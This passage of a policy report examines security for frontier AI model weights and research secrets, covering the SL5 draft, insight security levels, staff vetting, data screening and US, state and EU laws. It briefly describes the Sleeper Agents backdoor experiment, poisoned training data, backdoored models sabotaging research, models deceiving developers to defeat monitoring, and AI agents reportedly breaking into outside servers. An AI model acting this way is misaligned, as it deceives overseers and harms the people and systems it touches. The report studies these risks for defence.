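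The task force expects bandwidth to be scarce even for internal use. It suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. The drawback of removing the reasoning is that safety monitors read it, so they would have to run inside the enclave too.

Training across several sites creates a further conflict. Developers do this when no single site has enough chips or electricity. The copies of the model at each site must regularly exchange updates, and in the simplest method each update is about as large as the model itself. One exchange would take 93 days at one megabit per second. Compressing the updates and exchanging them less often would reduce the traffic, but probably not by enough.

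The draft keeps each enclave in a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Transfers above the limit would have to go by guarded, encrypted drive. A developer could carry updates between cities once a day, but only if its training method tolerated copies of the model diverging between updates. The task force calls this a key open question. Until someone answers it, the safest course under the draft is to train at one very large site, which limits who can comply and gives a saboteur a single target.

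The approach also depends on models staying much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. RAND warns that rate limits may become impractical if small models acquire dangerous abilities.

### When the encryption itself has a flaw

Many of these safeguards rely on encryption and digital signatures, some of which now look weaker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so better implementations would not remove them. The companies have told the US government but have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

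OpenAI and Anthropic say they see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the statement as a strong sign that a general collapse of encryption is not imminent. British officials have also confirmed the discovery and agree about the threat, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing files.

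The remedy is to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and should also withstand future quantum computers. They replace methods such as RSA but not ciphers such as AES-256. Weights encrypted on a developer's disk are therefore probably still safe, unless their key was itself protected by a method such as RSA. This is an inference from the advice, and only people who know the details can confirm it.

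The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. This danger is moderate for weights, because a model that a spy decrypts in two years will be far behind the frontier. Stored messages about research methods or security arrangements could stay useful for longer.

Forged signatures would be worse, because the SL5 draft relies on signatures to decide what code may run in an enclave, what firmware a chip accepts and whether a chip is genuine. An attacker who could forge the right signature might load software that switches off the other protections. The factory builds some keys permanently into each chip to prevent tampering, so if one of those keys uses a weak method, the developer may have to replace the chip.

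This conflicts with another lesson of the episode. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and describes agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, as the real measure of readiness. A key that nobody can alter is secure against tampering but prevents such changes. Designers could build in two keys based on different mathematics and require both signatures, though this would add complexity.

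The draft also calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. This protects against a mistake by one manufacturer, but not against flawed mathematics used in both devices. A revised standard should require post-quantum methods on these links, ideally a different one in each device. The hardened conduits, the air gap and the bandwidth cap depend much less on mathematics, so sending encrypted traffic through an alarmed conduit is easier to defend now than in March 2026, when it may have looked excessive.

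Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new post-quantum standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The companies that host their systems must also migrate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two developers and two other companies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports migrating as soon as possible but gives no dates.

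The disclosure should not lead a developer to prioritize perfecting its encryption algorithms over limiting how much of its development team can access the weights. Most of RAND's 38 attack routes bypass encryption through stolen credentials, software flaws or people.

### What the draft leaves open

The SL5 draft appears to still be at version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues updated its web edition on 4 June 2026. The December disclosure is a good reason to produce version 0.2.

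The task force has left several basic design questions open. It has not set a figure for the bandwidth limit, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. It has not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. It also doesn't know whether commercially available encryption devices are good enough against the most capable states. Government agencies and their contractors can buy stronger ones, but an ordinary company would need the government's help to get them.

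The encryption devices between sites must block all traffic when they fail, so a single fault could halt the work of thousands of chips. The task force has not yet worked out how to provide spares without creating a way around the protection.

The pilot sites that Nevo proposes could show how much data researchers really need to take out of an enclave and how often the encryption devices fail, but not whether suitable chips will exist by 2028 or 2029, which depends on the manufacturers.

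## What would they require of staff, suppliers and research secrets?

A bandwidth limit protects model weights because the files are so large, but it can't stop one researcher from telling another about a new training method. Such methods are algorithmic insights, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to cover them. Many of the added measures restrict people rather than machines, as do the SL5 draft's rules for vetting staff.

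### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but research insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, whiteboards and the memories of everyone who works with them. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

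Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or cut it nearly threefold each year. At that pace, a rival who was a year behind and stole all of the leader's methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The saving would carry over to later models, but only if the rival had the chips, data and skilled engineers to train them.

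Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights: the 38 from the study of weights and six new ones. The new ones are drawing secrets out of an employee in a friendly conversation, approaching former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, hiding recording devices inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information it contains. Some of these take little skill. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking. A company's own AI tools are also a risk, because a coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

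The study's 20 experts considered human spying and careless talk the most serious threats. Ten attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten contributed in writing. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the study is better evidence of how secrets leak than of which restrictions researchers could work under. The appendix it cites for the full scores covers a different subject, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

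### Five levels for research secrets

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level adds to the one below it and assumes that the developer also protects the weights.

| Level | Main additions | Burden on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring for intrusions; test models kept off the public internet; confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Minimal |
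| ISL2 | Sensitive work shared only with teams that need it; training about spies; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; review of papers and social media; travel rules; reporting of relationships; searches on leaving secure areas | Changes how the company operates |
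| ISL5 | Staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work on insights; clearance by a single country; possibly housing on site | Security comes before convenience |

A compartment is a set of files and people that the company closes off from everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Without protections, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, the company logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2, the team that owns the recipe sends the researcher a summary of the part she needs.

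At ISL3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and the system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her compartment on a physical drive that two people handle together.

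She gets an answer every time, but this is an easy case because she knows exactly what to ask. Researchers also make progress by noticing connections that nobody thought to ask about, and compartments make this much harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that confining people to one compartment is particularly difficult in AI research, where work often combines ideas from several areas.

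They think many developers have probably already adopted the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, and that ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do. They offer no survey of companies to support this. In their example, they label ISL1 "current best practice" and describe the limited sharing at ISL2 as a real departure from the open culture of many organisations. It seems safer to assume that ISL1 is common and that many companies only partly meet ISL2.

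### Vetting the staff

The SL5 draft would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on the holder's access to covered models and critical systems. The federal rule *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR) sets three levels for US government national security positions.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
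| SenL-3 | The same form; closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Adds intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for people who look after weights; restrictions after leaving |

Even staff at the lowest level would fill in a form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company would screen them again every 18 months, and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. It would also repeat the checks when someone moved to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raised a concern.

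Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for people with custody of the weights, but their building rules imply a much larger group. Every machine and workstation on the closed network has to be in a Red Zone, a shielded area that only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. A researcher who used the network every day would therefore need either the highest clearance or a constant escort who had it. Thiergart and colleagues should specify which in their next draft, because the answer determines whether the strictest rules apply to a few dozen people or to most of the research staff.

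The draft also expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state. An employer can check public records and phone referees, but it can't search intelligence files. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers have begun to recruit from US intelligence. Former intelligence officers know how spies work, but hiring them doesn't give a company access to the government's files.

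Government clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the spies Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, were American officials with high clearances who spied for many years. It is therefore important to limit what any one person can do. Under the draft, sensitive operations on the weights require two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. If one employee in 100 secretly worked for a foreign state, the chance that two picked at random both did would be about 1 in 10,000. The real protection would be weaker, because a spy may be able to choose a careless partner.

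The two-person rule works for weights but not for insights, which a researcher can carry away in memory. After the researcher leaves, the company has little protection except a contract. The draft does not spell out the restrictions on former staff. It also lists as unresolved whether the monitoring it calls for would be legal under privacy laws in states such as Illinois and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

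### Chips and other supplies

Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. They want developers to keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continuously, and write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. Engineers at outside suppliers would receive sensitivity levels too. The standard would therefore affect many companies that have never trained any of the few models it covers.

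Developers would inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. They would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work. Sampling works well for finding design faults, which affect every chip, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 had been altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them less than 10% of the time, and even then the test might not detect the alteration.

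Buying from several manufacturers would limit the damage any one of them could do. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the most sensitive compartments use separate suppliers. This is hard because so few companies make leading AI chips, so the draft allows other precautions where there is no alternative supplier. The US government runs a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts.

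### Screening outside data

An attacker can also tamper with training data. The staging area in the SL5 draft would handle everything from outside that a model might read, including training sets, test questions, code, images and video. Its automated detectors would use stricter settings for riskier material. Developers would record which version of a detector had checked each item, so they could rescan old data when detection improved.

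People would review only what the detectors flagged, and perhaps only a sample of that, because they could hardly check more. With a billion documents and one false alarm per thousand, the detectors would flag a million harmless ones. Poisoned data that the detectors missed would therefore get through without human review.

Reliable detection is still an unsolved problem, and Thiergart and colleagues say it will take research breakthroughs. Developers also can't count on removing the damage later. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model began inserting security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could do the same.

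Screening is still worthwhile against clumsy attacks, but a developer should assume that some poisoned data will get in. The air gap and bandwidth limit would make it harder for a backdoored model to leak the weights, but would not stop it from quietly sabotaging research inside the closed network. People would therefore need to check important results independently.

### The case against closing up research

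Much of the burden would fall on foreign-born researchers. At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, could see the most sensitive insights, and the company could not routinely share them with foreign staff. AI companies faced a similar restriction in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Before then, a group of cybersecurity executives had asked it to do so, arguing that the controls could help America's adversaries, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic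 AI models* (2026) reports.

Espionage cases can also cast suspicion on a whole group. After OpenAI reportedly found a spy at its office, the conservative site HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). Supporters of nationality rules have a serious argument, since a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. But asking everyone with sensitive access about ties that could expose them to pressure addresses this danger more directly than excluding people by passport, because an American citizen may have relatives in that country too and a foreign colleague may have none. The SL5 draft has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

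Strict rules could also drive away talent. Anthropic warned in a filing with US regulators that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 people for the company's H-1B visas, which are for specialised workers. Unlike visa limits, security rules would also put off many Americans, since few people want their employer to control their travel or ask about their relationships. Rules that are too strict can also cause the leaks they are meant to prevent, because researchers who leave in frustration take their insights with them.

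Another drawback is that companies would publish less science. At ISL4, a company would review any paper or blog post that might touch on a sensitive insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret. The transformer and many other important methods spread because their inventors published them. Published methods benefit outsiders, including the small developers and university researchers whom a narrow standard is supposed to spare.

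The best reply to all three objections is to close off only a few projects. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and most of its research at ISL2, and reserve compartments for the methods that would help a rival most. Some insights lose their value within weeks, which is hardly long enough to justify a compartment. But a company may not recognise that an idea is important until many people know it. It would probably have to choose whole lines of research to compartmentalise in advance, such as work on automating AI research, and accept that some valuable ideas from elsewhere will leak.

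Secrecy can also hide safety problems. Dividing research into compartments leaves fewer colleagues who might notice a model behaving dangerously, and governments can also restrict outside checks. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers until it had made sure US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House has also said it will keep its framework for examining new models before release secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Publishing a test for dangerous abilities in full could help people misuse a model, but that risk doesn't justify hiding who does the testing or what happens when a model fails.

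Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but it expressly covers only staff who report security concerns, not those who report that a model is unsafe. At ISL4 the company would also monitor the content of communications by employees in sensitive roles, and circulate slightly different versions of secret documents to trace leaks. These measures could make it harder to speak up, because they would also help the company identify whistleblowers. A standard that permits this much surveillance should also protect staff who report unsafe models, and name an outside body cleared to receive their reports.

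## What security duties do existing laws and current bills contain?

The measures that RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mention the security of model weights. All three let developers choose their own safeguards but require them to publish a plan and follow it. European law imposes a general duty to protect the most capable models, and a voluntary code adds detailed measures. The most developed bill in Congress would let a federal official set minimum requirements for developers' plans, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-September 2026.

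### Three state laws on one template

California acted first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text, reproduced in the public archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total.

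Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Another is the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

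New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one very close to California's, with the same thresholds and wording on weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state that are doing academic research on AI models.

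Illinois was the third state to use this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it delays the duty to have a framework, which includes the only clause on weight security, until 1 January 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives the earlier date for the duty to protect weights. During 2027, large developers will have to register with the state, and all frontier developers will have to report serious incidents and publish information about new models.

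Few dispute that a frontier developer should protect its model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found measures to protect weights in nearly all of them. The rules differ much more in how specific they are.

### What the state laws leave out

The security clause covers copying and tampering, by employees as well as outsiders. It doesn't mention algorithmic insights, the destruction of weights or distillation. A developer's plan could therefore be lawful even if it did nothing to stop a researcher from taking an unpublished training method to a competitor.

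The word "unreleased" could also cause trouble, because it might mean either weights the developer has not published or the weights of a model not yet on sale. The first reading makes more sense, since a closed model's weights are just as valuable to a thief after customers begin to use it. But a company that wanted to do less could argue for the second. The federal FRONTIER bill avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

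All three laws bind developers, not the companies that store or run models for them. A hosting firm such as Fireworks AI has no duty under these laws to secure a customer's weights unless it has trained a frontier model itself. A developer's framework must address outside parties, so the developer could pass requirements on to them through contracts, but the laws don't oblige it to.

The revenue test leaves another gap, because a company that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year does not need a security plan. It must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A young company that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue could hold a model as dangerous as any other without a security plan. The main civil penalties in all three states also apply only to large developers,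 so smaller ones face little penalty for neglecting their duties.

Companies that only adapt another company's model are less likely to be covered. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, so a small firm that downloads and fine-tunes a frontier model should fall outside both laws. The Illinois definition is less explicit, and such a firm might want legal advice.

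California's legislature said in the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that the state might need further legislation if those companies' models came to pose catastrophic risks, which it said might happen in future.

### Can a company break a promise it wrote itself?

The state laws get their force from making it a violation for a developer to fail to comply with its own framework. If a developer's framework promises to require two people for every copy of the weights, letting one engineer copy them alone breaks the law, even if nobody steals anything. The same act is not a violation if the developer never made that promise.

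The laws therefore give companies a reason to make modest promises. Steven Swift, who runs the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that a similar federal proposal would lead companies to publish conservative statements with little effect on how they behave. His worry seems justified, since many of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 relied on phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate.

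Companies can also change their plans. A large developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. In May 2025, before any of these laws took effect, Anthropic decided to exclude more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must stop. That decision would probably have been lawful under all of these laws, provided the company explained it. The drawback is that a company can lower its standard when it proves hard to meet.

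There is still a good case for starting this way. RAND's experts disagreed about what SL3 and above require, so a legislature that copied RAND's lists of measures into law in 2025 would have made some mistakes permanent. The existing laws also prohibit a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This may discourage companies from claiming a security level they haven't reached.

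Developers may redact from their published plans whatever would endanger their trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, but the public will often be unable to tell whether the redacted defences are strong or weak.

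The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In each state, only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Such a fine is unlikely to persuade a developer to build a shielded data centre, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit accusing it of lying about security might influence it more.

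### Thefts that nobody has to report

The state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

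Under this clause, a developer would have no duty to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in the world. Weeks or years might pass before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people, and it could be impossible to trace the harm to the theft. The clause therefore fails to give governments a chance to respond before the damage is done, which is what a reporting rule is best suited to do.

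The California law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also includes damage to or loss of property. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about breaches of the law, and about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules give some protection to staff who think a model is unsafe, but a researcher with a different job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

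The reporting rules also fit AI agents poorly. Loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, when California's law was already in force, but nobody has reported any injuries. An incident without injury must also be reported if a model deceives its developer to defeat its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the July attack qualifies is debatable. The American agencies' later definition of a control incident fits the case much better.

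### Europe's duty and its code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission fine companies for breaches from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

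"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary. Most of the leading Western developers signed and Meta refused, but the Act's duty also applies to companies that don't sign.

The code has each signatory set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include outside attackers not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do soon. This is roughly the range of attackers in RAND's OC3. The code does not name states, but a company would find it hard to exclude them if its model would obviously attract a foreign intelligence service.

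Signatories then have to adopt measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists these measures, which include keeping a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypting the files, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and running models in sandboxes that make it harder for them to copy themselves out. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but the code still prescribes safeguards in a way that no American state does.

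Two other features address problems in the American laws. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been harmed. The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption follows the argument that guarding a model is wasteful once thieves can get a better one for free. It needs careful use, because a model can be less capable than an open-weight model overall but better at something dangerous.

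The European rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they are poorly suited to models it keeps in-house. California's law is better on this point because it applies once a developer begins training a model, whether or not the developer ever sells it.

### The federal bills

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in Congress in December 2024, would have required developers to follow cybersecurity standards and banned them from deploying risky models. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

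The current proposals date from June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Khan reports that in the same week OpenAI released its blueprint and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The draft covers many subjects, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* considers the rules for frontier models the most important part for many developers.

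The draft would require developers' frameworks to cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights and would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements, Roll Call reports. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year to write voluntary security guidelines and evaluate models. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That audit could be among the draft's most useful provisions, since outsiders have no other way to check how secure the developers are.

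The draft would also bar states for three years from making their own laws on the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. The three state laws differ little on frontier security, and two of them have not yet taken effect. Replacing them with a federal law that is no stronger would not improve the protection of model weights.

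In July the sponsors took the frontier rules out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that this bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), had five original cosponsors from both parties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover many of the well-funded young companies that the state laws miss, although a laboratory with almost no revenue would still fall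 outside the higher tiers. The under secretary of commerce who runs the scheme could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

Large and very large developers would need a framework that covers the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights, similar to what the state laws require. But the under secretary would also have to issue regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These would set minimum requirements for frameworks on every subject the bill lists, including weight security. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the regulations would be due by 30 June and the developers' first frameworks on 1 January 2028.

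These regulations could turn a duty to describe security into a duty to achieve it. The bill would let the under secretary require, for example, that every framework provide for hardware limits on how fast model weights can be transferred out, or only that each framework contain a section on access control. The bill's penalties for frameworks attach to a section that contains no reference to the regulations. Congress should refer to them there so that nobody can argue that ignoring the minimum carries no fine.

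Independent organisations would also judge whether the very large developers' frameworks and precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Smaller developers would be checked only on whether they had followed their own plans.

The FRONTIER Act would impose much stronger reporting requirements than the state laws do. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, would count as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured. All frontier developers, whatever their size, would have to report incidents within 72 hours, so the federal government would learn of a theft while it could still respond.

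The bill may have the opposite problem of requiring too many reports, because it doesn't define "loss of control". If every escape from a test environment required a report within 72 hours, officials could struggle to find the serious ones. It would help to borrow the definition of a control incident from the agencies' October guidance, along with its separate category for near-misses.

A frontier developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. That is in the same range as the European fines, and all but the richest companies would find a security programme cheap by comparison.

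### Could the government order better security?

The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closer than any other American law or bill described here to letting officials prescribe a particular safeguard for a particular model. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. An order could depend on whether the developer had certain safeguards or security measures in place. For example, the secretary could forbid a company to run a model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

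The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from how a developer stores a model, but the secretary could restrict only development, deployment and internal use. If a company shut down a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with its prototype, and then guarded the stored weights badly, the secretary might have no activity to suspend. Adding "storage" to the clause would fix this.

More surprisingly, the FRONTIER Act's list of subjects for frameworks omits the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers, although the bill does require regular reports on the risks of internal use. The state laws require frameworks to address this risk, and so did the June draft, according to Roll Call. The bill dates from 22 July, the day after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports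 that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September. Restoring the missing subject to the list would be a simple start.

The bill has little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. A new Congress could take up the same text but would have to start the process again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

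Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which draws on Reuters. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover model weights. The power to block a release would not by itself protect a model from theft before release, when it may be most valuable to a rival.

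### Export licences

Export law controls who may receive a model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department returned to licences with short-lived controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Although the controls named only these two models, they led to a worldwide suspension.

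A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because people who steal weights won't seek permission. It can help when a company wants to place weights in a foreign data centre, because the government can make its permission depend on how well the site protects them. For that purpose, controlling the weights makes more sense than controlling every foreigner's use of the model. A rule that treats the two alike imposes a heavy burden and adds little security.

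### The rules compared

The table covers the main duty to secure weights under each law or proposal. "Operations" means the arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law or proposal | Who has the duty | Duty to secure weights | Who chooses the safeguards | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a plan | The developer | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
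| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Publish and follow a detailed plan | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Publish and follow a plan | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; plans due from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | The developer, guided by a list of measures if it signs the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
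| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan | The developer, with voluntary federal guidelines | $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a plan | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements and emergency orders | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
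| Senate draft | Developers of the most capable models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No text published by 14 September 2026 |

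## How could the line around the most advanced models be drawn?

The American laws and bills pick out developers mainly by money and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Both are stand-ins for how much harm could follow if someone stole a model or tampered with it, which is the main concern of a security standard.

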